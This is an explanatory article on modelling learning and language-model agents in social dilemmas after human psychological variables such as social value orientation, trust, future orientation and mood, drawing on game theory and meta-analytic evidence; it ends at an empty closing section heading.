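# Modelling artificial agents on the social psychology of human cooperation: future orientation, trust, affect and social value orientation

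## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the four psychological variables

In a social dilemma, each party can gain by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if all do so. Fishing is a standard example. Each fisher profits from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every fisher takes one. Psychologists have studied such conflicts since the 1950s by having people play small games, often for money. Some people cooperate in these games much more readily than others, and researchers have linked the differences to four variables: how much people consider future consequences, how far they trust others, their mood, and how much weight they give to other people's outcomes.

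Computer scientists study the same kinds of game with programs that learn to play them, and some have borrowed the psychologists' variables. They represent a variable such as trust as a number, a belief, a reward or a written instruction in the program, and observe whether the program cooperates. In some cases this addition affects the program's behaviour in the way the trait affects a person's, but in others it shares only the trait's name. Telling these cases apart requires a little game theory and an understanding of how learning programs work and what the psychologists measured.

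### The games

In the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector earns T (temptation) and the cooperator earns S (sucker).

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game of cooperation and defection as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (R > P), more than the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (R > S), and more than an even chance of exploiting the partner or being exploited (2R > T + S). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, where exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one (T > R), fear, where mutual defection pays more than the sucker's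 payoff (P > S), or both.

Their payoffs for two classic games serve as the standard ones from here on:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear, the Stag Hunt contains only fear, and Chicken, a third classic game, contains only greed. In this usage, greed and fear are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states explicitly that the two words refer only to payoffs and not to what players think or feel.

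Whether a selfish player should take its partner's likely move into account depends on the game. Suppose the player believes that the partner will cooperate with probability q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, so defecting is better by one point for any value of q. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 2q + 1, so cooperating is better when q exceeds one half. Giving a selfish agent more trust can therefore change its choice in the Stag Hunt, but should have no effect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

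Not everyone has counted the Stag Hunt as a social dilemma. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, one of the first to define the term, required in 1980 that defecting give each player the best outcome whatever the others do, which is not true of the Stag Hunt. *The psychology of social dilemmas*, a review by Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), requires only that each player is sometimes tempted to defect and that everyone loses if all of them do. It calls games like the Stag Hunt assurance or trust dilemmas.

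Larger groups face two main kinds of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, each member decides how much to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. If four players share a doubled pot, a player who contributes one token gets only half a token back from it, while the group as a whole gets two. In a resource dilemma, also known as a commons dilemma, members take from a shared stock that regrows in proportion to what they leave.

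Two other games are very common in this literature, although neither is strictly a social dilemma. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who makes no decision, so *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a decision by a single person. In the trust game, a first player may send money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back.

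### The agents

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour from experience to obtain more reward. The reward is a number that the environment gives the agent after each move, such as one point for picking up an apple. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. To improve that rule, many agents continually update value estimates, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation.

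Those forecasts have to put rewards that arrive at different times on one scale, and the discount factor does this. It is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, and the agent multiplies reward by it once for every step of delay. The quantity that the agent tries to make large is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.99, the default in the experiments by Leibo and colleagues, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. With γ at 0.9 it counts for about 0.003%, which is as good as nothing.

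Their agents are deep Q-networks, or DQNs: neural networks that store one value estimate, Q, for each action in each situation. Learning consists of many small corrections. After a move, the agent adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the best action now open to it, compares the sum with its old estimate, and shifts the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the sum:

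Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, a′ stands for the actions it allows, and α is the size of the correction. The effect of a distant reward spreads backwards through the estimates one step at a time. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise moves at random. The share of random moves falls from 100% to 10%.

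Each of these agents learns independently. It treats the other player as part of the environment, like the walls and the apples, and does not reason about what that player is learning or intends. So there is no obvious way to represent trust in such an agent.

### Dilemmas that take many moves

Cooperation is a single choice in the games in the table, but in a sequential social dilemma the players act over many moves, and cooperating or defecting is a learned pattern of behaviour. Leibo and colleagues built one called Gathering, in which two players collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other player for a while. A player defects by regularly shooting its rival and then collecting apples without competition.

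The experimenter therefore has to measure cooperation, in this case by how often a player fires while both players are on the field. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The experimenter then pairs cooperative and defecting policies in every combination, averages what they earn over whole games, and enters the averages as R, S, T and P. If these averages satisfy the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

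*OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of test environments for agents, restates the definition for larger groups and keeps both fear and greed. There is fear if defectors earn more than cooperators when few players cooperate, and greed if defectors earn more when many do.

Results are also harder to interpret when agents have many moves. A player in the matrix game only decides whether to cooperate, but an agent in Gathering must also learn how to carry out its choice, and defecting is harder because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples. An agent that defects less than another may simply be worse at aiming. If researchers adjust part of an agent to represent a human trait and cooperation rises, the adjustment may have changed the agent's competence rather than its motives.

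### Agents that run on language models

Many newer agents instead get their decisions from a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, which reads a description of the situation and replies with a move. Designers usually steer these agents with written instructions, so a trait can be specified in a sentence about the character the agent should play. In *OpenSocialJax*, such agents meet the same environment several times, carrying a summary of earlier play from one trial to the next. *M3-BENCH* (2026), another test suite, begins with simple games meant to estimate an agent's baseline tendencies, which it describes in psychologists' terms such as self-interest, reciprocity and trust.

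*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that these agents had their strategies described to them and did not learn them by having stakes of their own. It cites the Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents in social settings, where few entrants did well across differently structured environments. This evidence is weak, because poor generalisation could have other causes and also affects learning agents. But the distinction is sound, because an instruction to be trusting is very different from a number inside a learning rule, and success with one is no evidence for the other.

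### The four variables

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own, and researchers often express it as an angle. Van Lange and colleagues report that it has received more attention than any other personality variable in this field. Psychologists commonly sort people into prosocials, individualists and competitors. Prosocials care about equal shares as well as large totals, which a single weight does not express.

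Consideration of future consequences (CFC) is a trait, measured by questionnaire, that covers both how much people think about the distant outcomes of their current actions and how much those outcomes influence them. A person could think about distant outcomes without being influenced by them.

Trust can mean a general belief that others are well-meaning, called dispositional trust, or a state expectation, which is a forecast of what a particular partner will do in a particular game. Someone who thinks poorly of people in general may still be quite sure of an old friend. The review adopts a definition of trust as an "intention to accept vulnerability" based on good expectations, so trust in this sense requires a willingness to take a risk as well as a favourable forecast.

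Affect means mood and emotion. Trait affect is a lasting tendency toward certain moods and emotions, while an induced mood is a temporary state that the experimenter produces. Findings about one may not hold for the other.

### The proposal of 2017

Leibo and colleagues related these four variables to learning agents in a short passage of their paper, after testing how changes to the game affected what the agents learned and before changing the agents themselves. They wrote that psychological research on why people cooperate was relevant to this work. Drawing on the review by Van Lange and colleagues, they listed all four variables as hypotheses from social psychology about individual differences in cooperation, and cited one study for each.

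The review lists *Time, Uncertainty, and Individual Differences in Decisions to Cooperate in Resource Dilemmas* (Kortenkamp and Moore, 2006) among the studies in which people high in consideration of future consequences (CFC) cooperated more. In this study, 112 people said how far they would limit their consumption in hypothetical resource dilemmas and also gave up extra credit points in a task with real stakes.

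The trust variable came from Parks and Hulbert (1995), *High And Low Trusters' Responses To Fear in a Payoff Matrix*. They ran public goods and resource games with and without fear, meaning the possibility that a cooperator gets nothing. High trusters cooperated more often than low trusters when fear was present, and equally often when it was absent.

The source for affect was Tan and Forgas (2010), *When happiness makes us selfish, but sadness makes us fair*. In three experiments, people in a good mood kept more for themselves and sad people divided more fairly. Leibo and colleagues summarised this as negative emotions promoting cooperation. But the experiments used the dictator game, which measures how generously people give when the recipient cannot respond. They do not show that the effect extends to cooperation in a social dilemma.

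For social value orientation, they named a 2016 paper by Joseph Austerweil and colleagues on other-regarding preferences in grid games, whose set-up they described as similar to their own. The paper appeared at a symposium on multi-agent learning, so work on this variable already had some presence in computer science by 2017.

Leibo and colleagues said that simple DQN agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to the four psychological factors and should not be expected to reproduce the full range of human differences. They still thought it interesting to see how far one could go with such agents. They then varied the discount factor, the amount of stored experience and the network size, but did not tie any of these settings to one of the four psychological factors.

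They limited their model to whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation, because DQN-type learning is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. This restriction matters because a person filling in a CFC questionnaire reports on thinking ahead, and a participant deciding whether to risk the sucker's payoff may well be deliberating. If deliberation produces the human effect, a habit learner that shows the same pattern does so through a different process.

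A footnote mentions the alternative of building more structure into the agents so that a change to one part has a clearer meaning. Much later work has taken this approach. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), for example, agents receive an added reward that depends on how others fare. One of the test games has a lever that benefits only someone other than the agent pulling it. Agents without the added reward never learn to pull it, while agents with a strong enough weight on the others' true rewards do. A separate comparison with people would be needed to tell whether this weight affects behaviour in the way social value orientation does in people.

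### From a finding to a tested agent

The first step in building such an agent is to choose a human finding, and early mistakes are hard to repair later. The finding has to be well supported and come from a situation like the one the agent will face. The dictator game results on mood don't meet the second requirement if the agent will play a dilemma.

Next, the builder decides which part of the agent should represent the variable. The options include the reward, the discount factor, a forecast of the partner's behaviour, the learning rule and, in a language-model agent, the instructions. Interdependence theory, a framework from social psychology, helps with this choice by separating a game's stated payoffs from the value the player places on them.

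The situation must also allow the trait to affect behaviour. Even among people, high and low trusters would behave alike in a game where they had no reason to fear being exploited.

The last step is to test whether part of an agent represents the psychological variable its builder claims, and a rise in cooperation is not enough to show this. If the part represents dispositional trust, strengthening it should make the agent cooperate more in games that contain fear and should make no difference in games that do not.

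## Choosing human findings that are reliable enough to model

Leibo and colleagues cited one study for each of the four psychological variables. A single study is a weak basis for an agent, because its result may be a fluke or hold only for one game or one questionnaire. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better place to start. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 3,523 results from 770 studies with 152,077 participants, and estimated how 51 traits relate to behaviour in six games.

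The six games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods dilemma, the commons dilemma, the dictator game, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The estimates are correlations between a trait and prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, often at a cost to oneself. Cooperating, giving money away and accepting an offer all count as prosocial.

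For social dilemmas, the team drew on the Cooperation Databank, a catalogue of research on human cooperation that the Amsterdam Cooperation Lab was then compiling. They also asked researchers for unpublished results, which make up more than half of the total. This matters because journals tend to publish positive findings. The team's statistical checks showed little sign of such bias in the pooled estimates, but for 8 of the 43 traits they could compare, published effects were larger than unpublished ones. Someone who builds agents from journal articles alone will probably overestimate the effects of some traits.

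The participants all believed they were playing with other people, so the results may not carry over to people who know they face a machine. The six games also exclude the Stag Hunt, where trust can change even a selfish player's choice.

### The estimates for the four variables

The table combines the overall estimates with the breakdown by game in the *Supplemental Materials* to the meta-analysis. An asterisk marks a correlation that differs from zero at the 5% level, and a dash means there were fewer than three samples.

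| Game | SVO | Dispositional trust | Self-control | Impulsivity | Negative affect (trait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.26* | 0.14* | 0.03 | −0.05* | −0.05 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.32* | 0.12* | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.08* |
| Public goods | 0.25* | 0.16* | −0.03 | 0.01 | – |
| Commons | 0.18* | 0.01 | – | −0.18* | – |
| Dictator | 0.32* | 0.13* | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08* |
| Trust, first player | 0.27* | 0.16* | 0.04 | 0.00 | – |
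| Trust, second player | 0.40* | 0.11* | 0.00 | −0.06 | – |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 0.24* | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Ultimatum, responder | −0.03 | 0.05* | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Consideration of future consequences (CFC) is not listed separately among the 51 traits. The closest are self-control and impulsivity, but neither is a good substitute because a person can care about distant outcomes and still act on impulse. Only studies of CFC itself can therefore justify modelling it.

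Social value orientation (SVO) has the highest correlation of all 51 traits, and sadism has the lowest, at −0.18. Trust has a smaller but well-established effect, based on 144 samples. The estimate for negative affect comes from only 21 samples and 2,216 people, and is too close to zero to justify modelling it.

### What a correlation of 0.26 means

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in one variable that the other accounts for. SVO's correlation of 0.26 with cooperation therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance in people's behaviour, and trust accounts for about 2%. If SVO and cooperation both follow a bell curve, a person in the more prosocial half of the population has a 58% chance of being in the more cooperative half, compared with 50% for a trait with no effect.

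These effects are small, but correlations in social and personality psychology are typically around 0.2. Most of the studies also recorded only one decision per person, which is a noisy measure. Thielmann and colleagues expect higher correlations when researchers observe the same person many times. An experimenter can run an agent thousands of times and average out the noise, so a parameter may predict an agent's cooperation far better than SVO predicts a person's. That alone is no reason to reject the model. It is fairer to compare the direction of the effect and its pattern across games.

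SVO's lead over other traits is probably exaggerated. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to divide hypothetical sums between themselves and someone else. This closely resembles the dictator game, so some of the correlation between the two comes from the similarity of the tasks. That objection applies less to honesty-humility, a questionnaire trait that covers fairness and unwillingness to exploit others, and its correlation is still 0.20. Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet (2019), in *Situational Affordances for Prosocial Behaviour*, call it the basic trait most consistently linked to prosocial behaviour in earlier work. It is therefore reasonable to believe that concern for others affects how people play, even if SVO's correlation of 0.26 is somewhat too high. Real money makes little difference to the correlation for SVO, which is 0.25 in hypothetical games and 0.26 in paid ones.

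The averages also hide large differences between studies. For SVO, the 95% confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the average correlation, is narrow, from 0.23 to 0.29. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new study should fall, runs from zero to 0.53. The prediction interval is more useful to a builder, whose agent will always play in a new setting. Looking at one game at a time can narrow this interval, which runs from 0.17 to 0.48 in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

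The choice of game matters even more for trust, whose correlation with cooperation is 0.16 in public goods dilemmas and 0.01 in commons dilemmas. The commons estimate comes from only five samples and 432 people, so the true value could be somewhat higher. Still, a builder whose agents will harvest a shared stock has little reason to expect dispositional trust to predict cooperation well.

### How stable cooperation is

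People's cooperation is fairly consistent from one week to the next, which it must be for modelling it as a trait to make sense. In the earlier research that Thielmann and colleagues review, people who played the same game twice behaved similarly both times, with correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80. But the correlation between different games was only about 0.40, so behaviour in one game accounts for about 16% of the variance in another.

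SVO explains only part of even this modest consistency. It correlates with cooperation at 0.32 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.25 in public goods dilemmas. If measured SVO were the only thing making people consistent between these two games, their choices would correlate at about 0.32 × 0.25, or 0.08, which is a fifth of 0.40. The rest must come from other traits, from habits and beliefs that carry over between games, or from aspects of SVO that the tests don't measure.

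An agent with one "cooperativeness" setting that works equally well in every situation would therefore be more consistent than people are. For the same reason, a human result from one game is weak evidence about another, even when the same people play both.

### Affordances

Thielmann and colleagues explain the differences between games with four affordances, which are features of a situation that let a trait show in behaviour.

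| Affordance | When a game has it | What it lets show | Example traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | A player can gain at another's expense | Concern for others, however they behave | SVO, honesty-humility |
| Reciprocity | A player can respond to what another has done | Concern for others that depends on their behaviour | Forgiveness |
| Temporal conflict | Selfish behaviour now can be costly later | Control over immediate impulses | Self-control, impulsivity |
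| Dependence under uncertainty | A player's outcome depends on choices by others that the player does not yet know | Beliefs about whether others are well-meaning | Dispositional trust, risk-taking |

The dictator game involves only the opportunity to exploit, because the recipient can do nothing. A one-shot social dilemma involves both that opportunity and dependence under uncertainty, and repeating it with feedback adds reciprocity and temporal conflict. The ultimatum responder is the only role in the six games with no opportunity to exploit anyone.

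The team matched traits to affordances by reading each trait's definition and questionnaire items, and predicted a correlation only where the game had a matching affordance. For example, they expected trust to matter for the first player in the trust game, who has to guess how much the second player will return, but not for the dictator in a dictator game. They linked positive and negative affect to no affordance, so they predicted that lasting differences in mood would have no effect.

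Across all games, 27 of the 33 traits with a matching affordance had a significant correlation with prosocial behaviour, compared with 3 of the 18 without one. SVO fits the theory best. Its correlation is between 0.18 and 0.40 wherever a player can exploit someone, and about zero for the ultimatum responder, which makes sense because selfish and generous responders both have a reason to accept an offer. An agent's SVO parameter should produce the same contrast.

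The strength of the temptation matters as well. Thielmann and colleagues measured it with an index called K, which is lower when the players' interests conflict more:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The denominator is the sum of greed (T − R), fear (P − S) and the gain from mutual cooperation (R − P), so an increase in either greed or fear lowers K. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section has a K of 0.5. SVO correlated with cooperation at 0.33 in games with K below 0.4 and at 0.26 in the others. Caring about others is therefore more strongly linked to cooperation when defecting is more tempting, and a builder can also check whether artificial agents show this pattern.

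K had no significant effect on the correlation for trust. K combines greed and fear in one number, so the finding does not contradict Parks and Hulbert's result, which was about fear alone.

### Where the predictions failed

The evidence for the other three affordances is much weaker than for exploitation. Trust should have mattered mainly in games with dependence under uncertainty. But its correlation was 0.13 for dictators and 0.11 for second players in the trust game, close to the 0.15 for social dilemmas as a whole, even though neither role involves guessing what the other player will do. The team also predicted that trusting proposers in the ultimatum game would offer less because they would expect the responder to accept, but found no such effect.

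Their suggested explanation is that generous people expect generosity from others, so a person who scores high on trust often also has high concern for others. If so, part of the correlation does not come from predicting what a partner will do, and making an agent's forecast of its partner more optimistic is unlikely to reproduce all of it.

Temporal conflict was no better supported. Self-control and impulsivity had correlations near zero in most games, and repeating the interaction did not reliably strengthen them. The test was weak because each trait had only four samples from repeated social dilemmas with feedback. Thielmann and colleagues also point out that only selfish people may need self-control to cooperate, so averaging over everyone could hide the effect.

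The commons dilemma is an exception. Impulsive people took more from the shared stock, with a correlation of −0.18. This is the game in which taking less now leaves more for later, and Kortenkamp and Moore used the same kind of game to study CFC. The result suggests looking for effects of future orientation in commons dilemmas, but it comes from only 358 people in four samples, which is too little data to set a model parameter.

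The data also gave little support to the predictions about reciprocity. Forgiveness had its highest correlation, 0.16, in the dictator game, where the other player has done nothing to forgive. Agreeableness, which the HEXACO personality model defines as a tendency to be tolerant and forgiving, had a higher correlation in repeated dilemmas (0.18) than in one-shot ones (0.07), as predicted. But the figure for repeated dilemmas again comes from only four samples.

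The researchers registered their general hypotheses in advance, but the registration did not yet include the framework of four affordances. They later added some predictions and adjusted others, always before running the analyses. The successful predictions therefore warrant some caution, while the failed ones are more convincing because the team had every opportunity to make the theory fit.

A smaller meta-analysis with almost the same title, *Personality and prosocial behavior*, supports some of these findings. In it, researchers at the University of Georgia, Shepherd University and Stony Brook University used 15 published experiments with nearly 2,500 observations. Of the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, only agreeableness and openness were associated with prosocial behaviour. Thielmann and colleagues found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.12 for agreeableness,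 0.07 for openness and about zero for the other three. This agreement is reassuring about the method, but it does not test the estimates for SVO or trust.

The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law has been studying the affordance framework since 2022, and *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (2024) tests an account that combines traits with situations. For now, a builder can rely on the exploitation affordance but should treat the other three as hypotheses.

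### Traits, states, correlations and manipulations

A measured trait and an induced state can have opposite effects even when they share a name. In the dictator game, people with more trait negative affect gave slightly less (−0.08, from four samples), but people whom Tan and Forgas made sad gave more. These results are compatible because the first concerns a lasting trait and the second a passing mood. An agent needs a permanent setting to reproduce the first result and a temporary change to reproduce the second.

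The meta-analysis also does not establish causation. All its estimates are simple correlations, and traits overlap, so one trait may predict cooperation only because it tends to accompany another. Raising one parameter in an agent while holding the others fixed is a manipulation, and a correlation in people does not guarantee that manipulating the trait would have the same effect, as the case of trust shows. To reproduce a correlation faithfully, a builder would need a population of agents whose parameters vary together as the traits do in people.

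Experiments that change a variable are closer to changing a model's parameter than studies that only measure it. An experimenter can, for example, put people in a certain mood or change what they expect of a partner. These experiments can show cause and effect, but usually only for a brief state. Parks and Hulbert measured trust and manipulated fear, so their result shows that fear changes how much trust matters, but not that making people more trusting would make them cooperate.

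### A checklist

1. Start from a meta-analysis where one exists, and treat a single experiment as a hypothesis.
2. Use the estimate for the game the agent will play. Look at the number of people behind it and at the prediction interval as well as the average.
3. Make sure the game gives the trait an opportunity to show, and find a second game in which it should make no difference.
4. Check whether the test of the trait is so similar to the game that the two would correlate anyway.
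5. Establish whether the researchers measured a lasting trait or induced a passing state, and build the same thing into the agent.
6. If the human evidence is only a correlation, look for an experiment that changed the variable before claiming that the agent's parameter reproduces a cause.
7. Write down the expected direction of the effect, and how it should differ between games, before training the agent.

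## Deciding which part of an agent a psychological variable corresponds to

After choosing a well-supported finding about humans, a builder decides where in the agent to put it. Each of the four variables fits one of the five main options best. Written instructions, which only language-model agents can follow, could describe any of the four.

| Place in the agent | Variable | Reason | Main weakness |
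|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Social value orientation (SVO) | Sets what outcomes are worth, including other players' outcomes | A single weight misses prosocials' concern for equal shares |
| Discount factor | Consideration of future consequences (CFC) | Sets how much later outcomes count relative to earlier ones | Covers the influence of the future, but not thinking about it |
| Model of the partner | Trust | Holds the forecast of what the partner will do | Leaves out the willingness to take a risk |
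| Learning rule or passing internal state | Mood | Can affect many decisions at once and then fade | No standard formula links a mood to a setting |
| Written instructions | Any of the four | Often the only part of a language-model agent that a designer can reach | The model may adopt a trait's vocabulary without acting on it |

Both forms of trust fit in the agent's model of its partner. Dispositional trust can serve as the agent's starting estimate that a stranger will cooperate, and state expectation as its estimate after watching this partner play. If one agent starts at 50% and another at 80%, and the partner makes a move that is three times as likely from a cooperator as from a defector, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 75% and 92%. After three such moves, the estimates reach 96% and 99%. Modelling trust this way implies that dispositional trust matters most between strangers,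 a prediction researchers can test in people.

The case for written instructions draws on the appropriateness framework, one of the theories that Van Lange and colleagues review. According to this framework, people's decisions depend on what kind of situation they think they are in, how they see themselves, and which rule of conduct they apply. A prompt can state all three directly, but none of them corresponds to a single number in a learning rule.

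### Interdependence theory

The reward and discount placements come from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. According to the theory, people first transform a game's stated payoffs (the given matrix) into an effective matrix, which shows what each outcome is worth to them, and then act on the effective matrix.

Take the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose that a player counts each point the partner earns as half a point of their own.

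| Own move | Partner's move | Given payoffs (own, partner's) | Effective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1.5 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting is better in the given matrix and cooperating is better in the effective matrix. The transformation has removed both greed and fear, although the rules of the game are the same.

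McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied this scheme to learning agents. The reward from the environment corresponds to the given matrix, and an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds inside the agent, provides the transformation. The agent learns from the combined reward, which corresponds to the effective matrix.

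An agent's reward rule does not exactly match the given matrix. In the version of the theory that Van Lange and colleagues describe, the given matrix already reflects a person's needs and skills, while a reward of one point per apple reflects neither. An agent that aims badly gains less from attacking its rival than one that aims well, so the two face different given matrices in the psychologists' sense. To find an agent's given matrix, a builder has to measure the rewards its policies obtain.

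The review describes social, temporal, cognitive and affective transformations. In social transformations, people take account of others' outcomes, which corresponds to a reward term that depends on other players' rewards. In temporal transformations, they take account of later consequences, which corresponds to the discount factor. The discount factor has no effect in a one-shot game with no later consequences.

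Cognitive transformations come from ideas that recent events have brought to mind, and affective transformations come from states such as mood. Neither has an obvious counterpart in a formal model. A designer who wants to model a good mood has to decide whether it should raise the value of rewards, speed up learning from success or make the agent explore more, and the theory contains no guidance for choosing.

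Trust, by contrast, changes how likely the player thinks each outcome is, not what the outcome is worth. Goal-expectation theory explains why both matter. After reviewing twenty years of experiments, Pruitt and Kimmel concluded in 1977 that people cooperate only if they have the goal of cooperating and expect others to cooperate.

If mutual defection in the example pays 2 points instead of 1, it is worth 3 to the player who counts the partner's points at half value, while cooperating with a defector is still worth 2. Greed no longer gives this player a reason to defect, but fear still does, so the game is a Stag Hunt. Cooperating is now the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, so an agent that values its partner's points will still defect if it thinks cooperation is less likely than that.

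Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, prove a general result of this kind. They add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and work out the smallest multiple that makes mutual cooperation stable. When S is zero, as in the games here, it is

(T − R) / (2R − T)

The formula does not contain P because this adjustment addresses only greed. If P is greater than T − R in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the adjustment turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Changing an agent's preferences may therefore not be enough to make it cooperate, and its expectations may also have to change.

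### Why behaviour does not settle the placement

Different internal parts can produce the same behaviour. Economists call this an identification problem, because the data do not identify which explanation is correct.

In the standard Stag Hunt, a selfish player will cooperate if they think the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate, while a player who counts the partner's points at half value will cooperate at any probability above zero. A single cooperative move could therefore come from a selfish player who is optimistic about the partner or from a kind player who is pessimistic. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma separates them, because the selfish player defects and the kind player cooperates.

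Researchers can also measure preferences and beliefs separately. By accounting for differences in both, Ackermann and Murphy (2019) explained more than half of the variance in people's choices in public goods games. Over repeated rounds, people updated their beliefs, and their preferences also changed somewhat in response to what others did. An agent with a fixed social weight and an adjustable forecast would reproduce only the change in beliefs.

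Patience has a similar double. Suppose that a game continues after each round with probability δ, and that the agent also discounts by γ. A reward t rounds away arrives only if the game has continued t times, which has probability δᵗ, so the expected return is

r₀ + γδr₁ + (γδ)²r₂ + (γδ)³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ and the probability δ that the game continues affect the agent only through their product, γδ. An agent with γ = 1 in a game that has a 75% chance of continuing after each round has the same expected return, for any course of action, as an agent with γ = 0.75 in a game that never ends. The learning rule of a deep Q-network (DQN) also depends, on average, only on this product. When a game ends there is no next situation to value, so on average the agent corrects its estimate towards r + γδ max Q(s′, a′).

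People seem to treat the two differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, had students play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same factor, 0.75, applied in several ways. When each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, 75% of first moves were cooperative. The figure was 53% when students first played four guaranteed rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, and the random ending began only after those rounds.

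Shrinking payoffs cannot be the whole explanation. In a third version, payoffs did not shrink, but students played in blocks of four rounds and learned only after each block whether the game had already ended. Cooperation was 61%, also significantly below 75%. These differences don't contradict standard theory, which allows both cooperation and defection in all these versions. They do mean that a builder should put findings about the chance of meeting again in the rules of the game, and findings about how much people care about later outcomes in the discount factor.

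The discount factor is also hard to separate from the reward function. For example, suppose an agent can take one apple now, or leave it and get two on the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 apples, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the agent takes the apple now. But if the designer adds an intrinsic reward of 0.3 for leaving the apple, waiting is worth 1.1 and the agent waits even with the lower γ.

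Economists face this problem whenever they estimate patience from people's choices. Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that, without further assumptions, a researcher can pick any discount factor from zero up to one and find payoffs that fit the observed choices. Many researchers simply assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

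As a remedy, Abbring and Daljord study changes that affect future payoffs but not current ones. In the apple example, the experimenter could delay the two apples from one step to three. The patient agent still waits, since they are worth about 1.46 to it, but the impatient one now takes the single apple. In general, this kind of evidence narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, and not always to one. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead uses assumptions about the shape of the payoffs, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that in some settings observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount rates is enough.

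The learning rule makes it harder to decide which part of an agent a variable corresponds to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A person who shares food might value sharing and plan well, or hate sharing and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the second explanation is about as simple as the first. Researchers need some assumption about how people plan before they can infer what people value.

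A builder can read an agent's parameters directly, but nobody can do this with a person. So even if an agent's behaviour matched human behaviour perfectly, the two could have different causes.

### Three uses with different standards

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the agent is for. Some designers use psychology only as a source of ideas for making agents cooperate. Roesch and colleagues tested their payoff adjustment in two games in which groups of agents collect apples, and found that adding 100 times the group's total reward to each agent's own clearly improved the groups' performance. With this adjustment, each agent values every other player's reward at 99% of its own. For these designers, the adjustment succeeds if the groups do better, whether or not people care that much about strangers.

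A finding about humans can also be a hypothesis about agents. Parks and Hulbert's experiment suggests that agents with more optimistic forecasts will cooperate more in games that contain fear. If they do not, the prediction fails, but the researcher still learns something about agents. Leibo and colleagues similarly describe their aim as finding out what social effects a given learning rule produces, not what an agent ought to do. The test is fair if the researcher makes the prediction in advance and the agent's design does not guarantee that it comes true.

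The most demanding use is to treat agents as models of people. McKee and colleagues suggest that agents with an SVO could become a "modeling tool" for social psychology. Such a model has to match human data better than rival models do, including in cases where people fail to cooperate. Good results for the group are not evidence of this, because an agent that cooperates more reliably than people do may be a worse model of them, even if it is a better design.

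### How much structure an agent needs

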